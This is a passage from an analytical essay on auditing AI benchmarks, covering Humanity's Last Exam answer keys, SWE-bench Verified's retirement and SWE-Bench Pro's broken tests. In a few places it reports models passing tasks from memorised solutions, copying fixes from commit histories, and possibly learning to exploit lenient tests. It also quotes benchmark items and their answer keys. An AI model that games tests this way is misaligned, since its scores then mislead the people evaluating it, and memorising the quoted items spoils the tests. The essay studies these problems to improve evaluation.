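Much of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% comes from the different rules they used. Under the rule closest to FutureHouse's, the organisers got 25%, and sampling error could easily explain the remaining four points. Both sides seem to have found that at least one expert rejects the answer key in about a quarter of these questions, but they disagree about how many of those objections are right.

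The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can easily miss something. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. That is a good reason to have more people review a question before discarding it. But question authors have a stake in the outcome, and an author who knows more about a narrow topic than anyone else in the discussion may persuade the others even when the answer key is wrong. An expert with no connection to the exam or to FutureHouse would be a better final judge.

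They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm. This may explain why an answer lacks published support, but it is a weak defence when published work contradicts the answer. The organisers describe HLE's answers as unambiguous and easily verifiable, but nobody outside the laboratory can verify an unpublished result.

They also say that some reviewers misunderstood the multiple-choice questions and looked for an answer that was right in general instead of the most plausible option. This is a fair point about those questions, but it does not apply to the three-quarters of the exam that is not multiple-choice.

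### HLE-Verified: repairing the whole exam

FutureHouse examined only two fields, but Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Their experts came from two outside suppliers and an internal team, and most had master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale (the written solution). AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and accepted an item only if they had positive reason to believe that both the question and the answer were sound. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

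The second stage dealt with questions that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them. Repairs could not change what a question was meant to test. The process produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 stayed in a separate uncertain set, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

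Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the rationale, which is not used in grading, so fewer than 1,143 questions had wrong keys. The scores of the seven models that Zhai and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of how many text-only questions had a changed question or answer. After the repairs, scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions as a whole and by 30 to 40 points on the changed ones. For most of the models, the first gain is about 26% of the second. If the whole rise came from the changed questions, they make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

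No model overtook another, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had been tied, ended 0.6 points apart. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was typical. Epoch AI's 2026 audit of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Scores there also rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same, as Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports.

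Using AI models to suggest repairs could bias the new answer keys towards answers the models already tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the suggestions only as supporting evidence. The tested models got about half of the repaired questions wrong, so the experts evidently did not just copy the models' answers.

Some repairs correct plain mistakes. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key gave the site of damage as the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The experts changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

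Others are more debatable. One computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because a graphics processor performs the two calculations in slightly different ways. The repaired answer is exactly 1, as the theory predicts. But an engineer who ran the check might well see a rate just below 1, so the original answer could reflect the kind of practical experience that HLE's organisers wanted to include. Rewriting the question to specify theory or practice would have been safer than changing the answer.

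The results for biology and medicine are also relevant to the FutureHouse dispute. Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the answers invalid among the questions in that category that did not pass the first stage. They do not report the share that passed in each subject. If it was the same as in the whole exam, about 28% of all the biology and medicine answers were invalid, close to FutureHouse's 29%. This estimate gives some support to the higher figure, although it rests on that assumption and the two sets of questions differ.

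### Physicists recheck a strong model's failures

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched faculty members and graduate researchers to questions in their own subfields. They examined only the HLE physics questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The audit reduced the set from 202 questions to 116, and the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

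Removing questions the model had failed was enough to produce that rise. A score of 47% on 202 questions means about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116. The physicists had reasons for calling questions flawed, and most of the errors they examined came from the benchmark. But they did not look for faults in questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, where a wrong answer key might match the model's mistake. Auditing only the questions that one model failed also tends to favour that model in comparisons. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31 points, compared with 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

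*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower rate of faults. Its reviewers closely examined 99 of HLE's physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue had what coding auditors would call an underspecified prompt, because solving it required a maximum number of loading cycles that the question didn't give. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would lose the mark.

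Automatic graders of exam questions can also reject correct answers, as overly strict coding tests do. One question in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the key was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave no credit. A better grader could correct this kind of error throughout a benchmark, whereas engineers usually have to repair overly strict coding tests one at a time.

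### Public evidence, but few competent judges

The right answer to a chemistry question does not depend on who wrote it. An auditor can consult published papers, repeat a calculation or derive the result another way, then show the evidence to anyone who disagrees. In a coding item, however, the correct behaviour is often whatever the project's maintainers happened to choose, as with scikit-learn's `copy` argument.

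It is hard to find reviewers who can use the evidence for exam questions. An experienced engineer can get to know an unfamiliar codebase, but a chemist cannot learn enough anatomy in a few hours of reading to judge an anatomy question. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Perhaps only a few dozen people could answer that from their own knowledge, and the question's author may know most of them.

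A shortage of specialists limits how much an audit can cover. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Of the answers in engineering, the humanities and the remaining subjects that had not passed the first stage, they left about two-thirds to three-quarters marked as uncertain. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because they lacked the people and expertise for the others.

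Statistical methods can flag suspicious questions, but a specialist is still needed to judge whether the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong keys using patterns in many models' answers, and flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. On such questions, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same "wrong" option. The key could be wrong, or the option could be a distractor good enough to fool strong models, as GPQA's writers intended. The researchers were not specialists in these fields and could not reliably tell which, so they counted all of GPQA's answers as correct when they measured how well the method worked.

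## February 2026: auditing the tasks that models kept failing

In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain were confident that only 5% to 10% of its items were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. They noted that maintainers had merged every original fix and that three annotators had later approved every item. The merges are weak evidence, because a maintainer who merges a fix is judging the code, not whether a stranger could have written it from the issue text. But Brand and Denain also inspected some items themselves and calculated an error rate from the results.

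### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Brand and Denain looked at the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that all five had failed 85 of the 500 items (17%). They read 40 of these items, looking for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 items, or 6% of the benchmark, are invalid.

They then assumed that the same 35% rate applied to items that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raised the estimated share of invalid items to 10%, or about 50 items. At a 35% rate, 50 invalid items implies that there were about 143 items that at most two submissions had solved. The calculation assumes that none of the other 357 or so items, which at least three submissions had solved, are invalid.

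Brand and Denain had judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate. For example, they counted an item as invalid because the issue mentions a failure only with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. A careful engineer might well have handled both. They thought the error rate would be closer to 5% under looser standards.

### Six engineers for each task

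Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks in 64 independent runs and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Repeated runs help because a single failure can be bad luck. However, OpenAI does not define "consistently", so o3 may have solved some of the 138 tasks in many of its runs.

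At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, for a total of at least 828 reviews. Reviewing all 500 tasks this way would have taken at least 3,000. Watkins told Latent Space that she believed the engineers could also look at the models' solutions, which the 2024 reviewers did not have.

If any engineer flagged a problem, another team checked it. In 2024 a single serious complaint was enough to remove an item, but with six reviewers that rule would have removed far too many. The invented reviewers in the earlier example each catch 60% of defective items and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. Six of them would all miss a given defect only 0.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for three, but 74% of sound items would get at least one flag. The final count therefore depends heavily on the second team, and OpenAI's article does not report how many flags that team rejected.

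OpenAI found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks:

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests of functionality that the prompt leaves out | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All defective tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

OpenAI describes the 82 tasks in two ways that do not quite match. In the article's summary, it says their tests reject correct solutions, but in the body it calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or person. A test can reject most correct solutions and still accept those that happen to use the name it expects, so it is possible to pass some of these tasks by luck.

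### What 59.4% refers to

The headline figure is easy to misread as the error rate of the whole benchmark. In *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader first took it to mean that a quarter of the benchmark was wrong. Other readers corrected this to about one task in six (82 out of 500).

The 59.4% figure also counts tasks, not failures. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting memorised solutions, reports that test flaws caused 59.4% of o3's failures. The audit can't show that, because o3 may also have written bad code for a task whose tests were unfair. To find the cause of each failure, somebody would have to correct the tests and rerun the failed patches.

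If the engineers' flags are right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are defective. The share could be higher because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of those may have unfair tests that o3 passed by guessing or remembering a detail. Every 5% of the 362 that is defective would add 18 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points, to the total.

Low-coverage tests are especially likely to escape an audit of failures. When a wrong patch passes a weak test, the task counts as solved, so it never reaches the reviewers. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues in which some model-written patches broke other parts of a project. These breakages go undetected because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. OpenAI had no category for low-coverage tests in February, but added them as a separate fault in its next audit.

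The true number could also be lower than 82, because the engineers were reviewing known failures and may have expected to find something wrong. OpenAI could have checked for this by mixing in tasks that o3 solved reliably, without telling the engineers which were which. If the engineers had flagged many of those too, either the benchmark had more faulty tasks than expected or the engineers were too quick to object. The second team could have reviewed those flags to determine which.

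### The gap between 10% and 16%

Brand and Denain's 6% figure covers only the 85 items that all five submissions failed, so it was bound to be lower than a count over the 138 items OpenAI audited. Their 10% figure is the better comparison because it covers a wider group of about 143 items. The remaining difference comes from the share of items found invalid, which was 35% of the items Brand and Denain read and 59.4% of those OpenAI audited.

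Chance explains only part of that. With 40 items inspected, the usual 95% interval around 35% runs from about 22% to 50%. The choice of items does not explain much either, because the 40 came from tasks that no leading system had solved, and such a group should contain more impossible tasks than one that includes tasks o3 sometimes solved.

The stated standards don't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain would call an item invalid for less serious faults than OpenAI would. They counted the negative-minutes item, whereas OpenAI was supposed to count only faults serious enough to make a task nearly impossible. The engineers may have applied that standard more loosely than its wording suggests.

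The remaining differences are the number of reviewers and the material they had. Each of OpenAI's tasks had at least six chances for somebody to notice a missing detail, and the reviewers could probably compare the reference with failed attempts. Brand and Denain knew the benchmark in detail, but they were only two people reviewing 40 items. Unstated requirements are easy to overlook, so they could plausibly have missed several.

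Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its own benchmark page. The page still gives the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

### An unstated name and two missing issues

The pylint-4551 task shows how a strict test can reject a working solution outright. The issue gives a small class whose constructor takes the argument `a: str = None`, and asks for a diagram that shows "something like" `a : String`. A solver can do this in many ways, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions.

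If `get_annotation` does not exist, Python stops with an error while loading the test file, so none of the tests in it can run. Any tests of older features in that file also count as failures, so a patch that draws the diagram correctly can appear to have broken the existing program. The same line imports two other functions, and a solver would have to match their names too if the original contributor had only just added them. OpenAI concedes that some models might create a function called `get_annotation`, but the task does not require it.

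The test names are not the problem in sympy-18199, which concerns a bug in `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`. This function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but according to the issue, the function misses it. In the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the answer should include 0 because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave no remainder when divided by 17. A short check for this case is enough to fix the bug.

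The original pull request also fixed two other issues and, according to its description, added support for composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. These are harder to handle. For instance, the square roots of 1 modulo 15 are 1, 4, 11 and 14, and the standard way to find them is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 and then combine the answers. A solver who read only the issue about x = 0 would have no reason to add support for composite moduli.

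SWE-bench's scripts were meant to give the solver the text of every issue that a pull request resolved. For this task, they supplied only the last of the three issues. Adding the other two would probably have made the task fair, but considerably longer.

### Why three reviewers accepted the pylint task

In its form, OpenAI had warned the 2024 reviewers about this fault and listed it among the most common problems. All three reviewers of pylint-4551 must still have rated its tests 0 or 1, because a single rating of 2 would have removed the task.

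The form's layout may have contributed, because it showed the gold patch directly above the tests. By the time reviewers reached the import line, they had seen `get_annotation` defined and could easily have forgotten that a solver would not know the name. The fault is also only one word in one line, and the rest of the file may have looked reasonable.

The reviewers also had no failed attempt to look at. The log from any solution with a different function name would have contained an import error for `get_annotation`, and a reviewer could have understood the problem in seconds.

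Chance alone probably doesn't explain why all three reviewers missed defects in the same tasks. By the earlier estimate, independent mistakes would have let fewer than 20 items with defective tests past all three, but OpenAI's new audit found 75 tasks with strict tests or tests of unstated functionality among the 500 it had kept. A stricter standard in 2026 may explain some of the excess. But the pylint task breaks a rule that was already on the form, so at least there the reviewers must have shared a blind spot, and a fourth reviewer reading the same page might not have helped.

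### When a model already knows the fix

Contamination, a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions, makes unfair tasks harder to recognise. OpenAI first noticed it in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. (Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so they don't necessarily account for that gain.)

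For example, the tests for django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The model wrote that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

GPT-5.2 could have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes without seeing SWE-bench, and a programmer who uses a recent version of Django might know it too. Filtering the benchmark out of the training data would therefore not have removed the advantage. Developers can mark a published test with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets them find and exclude copies later. But as Glaese pointed out to Latent Space, ordinary GitHub projects do not contain one.

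A model's pass on a task like this is weak evidence that the task is fair. If auditors cleared every task that some model had solved, they would clear the ones that only a model with prior knowledge could pass. Memory also affects which tasks get audited. If o3 remembered the fix for an unfair task, it may have solved that task consistently, which would have kept the task out of the 138. Remembered solutions can also mislead reviewers who compare patches. If a model names its function `get_annotation` because it remembers the original fix, the name can look like a natural choice.

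To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the issue text, the gold patch and the tests, and it got 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized. An AI judge rated how much new detail each model produced. Because GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI staff read the examples that the company published.

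All three models recalled some details of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's number to produce the corrected pattern for checking Django usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. A capable programmer could guess the pattern, but not the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition in the gold patch for django-11451 word for word but put it a few lines too early, although OpenAI writes that the model produced the exact patch. The task is to stop a login function from querying the database when it has no username. The model's version checks for this before the function looks for a username under another field name, so some legitimate logins would fail. Remembering the right words was not enough to produce a correct patch here, but for a test like pylint's, the right word may be the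 only thing a solution lacks.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* gives a rough idea of the scale by citing Liang and colleagues, who found that models could recall file paths from the benchmark's projects up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. Models did fairly well on the outside files too, so much of the 76% must be good guessing.

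### Scores above the apparent limit

If the 82 tasks that OpenAI called defective were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results. At that score the model fails about 30 tasks per run, so even if all of those failures were among the 82, it must have passed at least about 51 of them. Claude Opus 5, which later reached 97.0%, must have passed at least 67.

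Readers on Hacker News noticed the contradiction, and one asked whether Anthropic's models were now solving impossible problems. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote in the same thread that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, but any model below that still had room to improve. According to Latent Space, the original creators had put the practical ceiling at 87% to 95%. Watkins would not name a figure, though she thought models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination.

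Anthropic had checked for memorisation by using a Claude model to compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had reproduced it from memory. The checker looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches existed, and ignored overlap that any competent solution would have. A second program searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any compared model looked suspicious. At the reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. With all tasks included, its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points.

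Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, though it did not claim that memory played no part. The size of the remaining lead supports its conclusion. In one task, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. The pattern of scores was also consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

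But a better model can still have passed unfair tests. An otherwise original patch that borrows a single function name might well look independent to Anthropic's checker. The same limitation applies to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark. The paper compares agents' passing solutions with the gold patches and finds too little similarity for the agents to have copied whole patches, but it acknowledges that this does not rule out memorisation.

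Mythos Preview may also have guessed function names correctly. A model that has learned a project's conventions could choose the same name as the contributor, which is a useful skill but not the one the benchmark was meant to measure. It is also possible that some of OpenAI's 82 flags are wrong. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

When tests depend on a name the prompt doesn't state, an auditor could easily check whether the task is fair by changing that name in both the gold patch and the hidden tests, then running the models again. The pass rate should stay about the same if the prompt contains everything a solver needs, and fall sharply if models had been passing from memory or by a lucky guess. This would work for pylint's `get_annotation` and Django's `edit_only`, but not for sympy-18199, where the missing requirement is mathematical.

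### Retiring the benchmark

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training. Glaese defended the original work to Latent Space, saying the benchmark had been strong when models solved around 20% of it and had become poor only when the remaining differences depended on guessing a function's name.

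OpenAI could also have removed the 82 defective tasks and kept the rest. A model that solved 80.9% of all 500 tasks, including 31 of the defective ones, would have solved about 89% of the other 418, which leaves some room for improvement. But the cleaned version would still have been contaminated, and most of its tasks would have been small.

OpenAI's article discusses a few of the 82 defective tasks but does not list them all. A full list would have let outsiders check the flags and calculate such scores themselves. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) uses the benchmark's retirement to argue for a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under that rule, a leaderboard would publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

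OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 larger tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's models were behind Google's Gemini 3 on it at the time, according to Latent Space. Watkins explained that the new tasks were harder and more varied, and that the questioning method had found only slight familiarity with one or two of the projects. No model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

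These were good reasons to expect less contamination, but they had no bearing on whether the tests were fair. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro before putting it through the kind of engineers' review that had just disqualified its predecessor, and it withdrew the recommendation after doing that review.

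## July 2026: engineers and AI agents review SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. In an audit, the company had judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, had known about the faults in SWE-bench and had paid people to rewrite every task to avoid them. The rewriting prevented many unfair failures, but it left some requirements unstated and introduced a few errors.

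### How Scale AI built the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The 731 public tasks, the only ones outside auditors could examine, come from 11 open-source projects. Scale keeps another 858 secret to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from startups' private code.

Scale wanted harder tasks than SWE-bench's, so it excluded changes of only a few lines. The average gold patch edits 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, Scale chose open-source projects with licences such as the GPL, which make it legally harder to use their code in commercial training data.

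Deng and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project's code, whereas SWE-bench used pull requests linked to issues. The solver gets the older version, and the gold patch and hidden tests come from the differences between the two versions. The newer version had to fix a bug or add a feature and, as in SWE-bench, include fail-to-pass tests.

A commit doesn't need a linked issue, so this method finds more candidates, but many commits have almost no description. One from the email program Tutanota reads "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and nothing else. People therefore wrote new instructions for each task, in up to three parts:

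- The problem statement resembles a good GitHub issue. For the Tutanota task it explains which contact files the program fails to import, how to reproduce the failure and what should happen instead.
- The requirements list behaviour that the solution must have, based on the gold patch and the tests. If a test looks for a particular error message, the requirements are supposed to give its exact wording.
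- The interface, which some tasks don't need, gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of new functions and classes that the tests may call.

An interface section would have made the pylint task fair by specifying the name of the required function, `get_annotation`. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the solver has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The interface specifies the function name `fetch_google_book`, and the requirements include the web address format for requesting book data, neither of which a solver could reliably have guessed.

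Scale had professional engineers build the software environments, ran each set of tests three times to find unreliable ones, and had annotators remove tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task. Like OpenAI's 2024 form, these checks mainly protect solvers from unfair failures. Removing tests cannot fix a set that checks too little, and it can leave more of the requested behaviour unchecked.

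### What the requirements changed

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the added text by giving two models only the problem statements. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false negatives, where the tests reject correct solutions that use different names or behaviour.

That is probably a large part of it, but the requirements also make the work easier. The Open Library list names four files to change and describes how the parts should fit together, so a model that reads it has less to work out. Engineers could have separated the two effects by reading the patches that failed without the extra text and counting how many were correct.

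The same paper states that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone, but they seldom could under these tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that detailed requirements may make the tasks too prescriptive compared with real work.

### An early warning from 100 random tasks

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an outside auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged people not to switch to the benchmark. The review relied on analysis by Anthropic's model Claude. The auditor's two main complaints were that the tests were too lenient and the requirements too detailed.

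In one lenient case, from the forum software NodeBB, the task is to let people register with an invitation token and no email address, but both relevant tests still supply an email address. The original contributor had apparently just updated existing tests to match a function's new inputs. Such tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so they meet Scale's condition for a valid task without checking the new feature.

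In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require a wrong answer. A contributor had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the original tests. The instructions specify the correct behaviour, so a solver who follows them fails.

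The two complaints often describe the same mismatch between the requirements and the tests. Suppose the requirements list ten details and the tests check only six of them. If the other four matter to users, the tests are too weak. If they are incidental features of the gold patch, the instructions are too long and may give away part of the solution.

Anyone can confirm the flipt error by reading the test. The claim about which faults are most common is weaker, because it depends on how strictly Claude judged 100 tasks. Later evidence suggests that AI reviewers object too readily to detailed instructions. Scale had engineers check the flags that its own audits had raised, and Dan and colleagues found that the engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. For 26 of those tasks, the rejected claim was that the instructions leaked the solution.

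### Datacurve audits a rival

Datacurve, a company that sells training data, published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026 while launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had 10 model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its decisions with the official grades.

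| Error by the official tests | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a wrong patch | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Rejected a correct patch | 24% | 1.1% |

This description doesn't make clear what the percentages are shares of. If half of the 900 patches were correct, 24% would mean 108 wrongful rejections as a share of the correct patches, or 216 as a share of all the grades.

The effective sample is also smaller than 900 attempts, because a faulty test tends to reject correct patches from every model. If each faulty task rejected nearly every correct patch, a 24% rate would correspond to about 7 faulty tasks out of 30. The usual 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 30 is about 12% to 41%.

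Datacurve ran the judge and had a commercial reason to want a large gap between the two benchmarks. The judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests, so it was not simply erratic. But DeepSWE's tasks may have been easier for it to judge because Datacurve had also written their instructions. Engineers independent of both companies could have checked this by reading a sample of the disputed patches without knowing how the tests had graded them.

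Others soon found faults in DeepSWE. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the benchmark's 113 reference solutions against their own tests. All 113 failed at first because of a fault in Kim's set-up. After Kim corrected it, four still failed, even when rerun separately. Kim did not establish whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the software environment had changed since Datacurve built the benchmark. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so any benchmark builder could afford to run it before release.

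*Veritas* (2026), a paper on building automatic graders, checked for overly lenient tests by removing one piece of the reference patch at a time. In 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks it audited (34%), the tests still gave full marks to a patch with a piece missing.

This is consistent with Datacurve's 0.3% because the two audits measured different things. Datacurve counted wrong patches that models wrote, whereas *Veritas* looked for any incomplete patch that could pass. Models may rarely leave out the pieces that the tests fail to check. But a model trained to score well on such tests could learn to leave them out, so a low error rate today doesn't show that the tests are thorough.

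*TestJack* counted 29 underspecified prompts in DeepSWE, which could also be consistent with a 1.1% rejection rate if strong models usually guess the missing detail.

### The steps of OpenAI's audit

According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI published its audit on 8 July 2026, the same week it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

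OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it had less reason to defend SWE-Bench Pro than a company whose models did well on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in tests by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. In mid-June Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Codex's overall score then rose from 65 to 76.

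An automated filter first examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks (39%) as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two separate ways.

In one review, investigator agents based on Codex worked inside each project's code, where they could run the tests, inspect neighbouring files and study how earlier attempts had failed. This helped them recognise gaps that a solver could fill from the surrounding code. OpenAI ran the investigation several times for each task. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken.

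For the other review, OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's goals, the types of defect and borderline cases. Five engineers then reviewed each task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They labeled the kind of defect, rated its severity and cited concrete evidence, and they sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. This process identified 249 broken tasks.

The filter cut the reviewing work by more than half. At the 2025 replication team's average of 32 minutes per label, 1,430 reviews would take about 760 hours, compared with about 1,950 hours for five reviews of all 731 tasks.

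The Decoder describes one of OpenAI's examples, an Open Library task whose instructions called for a single space but whose hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail, even though the task had the kind of detailed specification Scale added to prevent unfair failures.

### Limiting anchoring

People who see someone else's answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. This was a particular risk here because the pipeline could supply a fluent explanation of a task's supposed flaw, and accepting an explanation takes much less effort than working through an unfamiliar codebase.

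OpenAI therefore had the engineers read the instructions, tests and gold patch and form their own view before they could use the pipeline's analysis or the record of a model's attempt. An engineer who reads the analysis first might look only for evidence that supports it, instead of comparing it with their own reasons for judging a test fair.

The protection was incomplete because the engineers assigned their labels after this second step, so a label could combine an engineer's own opinion with the pipeline's analysis. OpenAI does not report how often the analysis changed an engineer's mind. If the engineers had recorded a first label before opening the analysis, OpenAI could have compared their independent verdicts with the agents' and counted how many labels later changed.

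Changing the reading order also does not affect what the engineers expected to find. They reviewed only flagged tasks, and even if nobody told them so, they would probably have noticed that the tasks came with an analysis of suspected faults.

An engineer's verdict on a task could depend on how many tasks they expect to be broken. Suppose an engineer notices an oddity that is twice as common in broken tasks as in sound ones. If 30% of the tasks under review are broken, this task has a 46% chance of being broken, and the engineer should lean slightly towards clearing it. An engineer who believes that 70% are broken would put the chance at 82%.

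Someone who only wants to get each verdict right can reasonably take the high rate into account. But the engineers were supposed to check the filter, and a verdict from an engineer who trusts the filter's selection is only partly independent of it. Using five engineers does not solve this if all five have the same expectation and read the same analysis.

As with the February audit, OpenAI could have measured this bias by including unflagged tasks without telling reviewers which ones they were. Reviewing them would also have shown how many defects the filter missed.

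Scale's later repair project is an imperfect comparison. Its engineers started from claims made by an AI agent or judge, which should have anchored them more strongly, yet they rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. Their job was narrower than that of OpenAI's engineers because they had to decide whether a particular claim held, citing a file and line. An engineer asked whether anything is wrong with a large task has many more chances to find a problem. Scale also used a different filter and had a reason to keep its tasks.

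### Agreement between engineers and agents

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the defect categories assigned by the agent pipeline in 74% of cases. The Decoder describes this more broadly as agreement between the two sides. The engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes overlap more likely. Someone who picked two of the four main categories at random would include any given one half the time.

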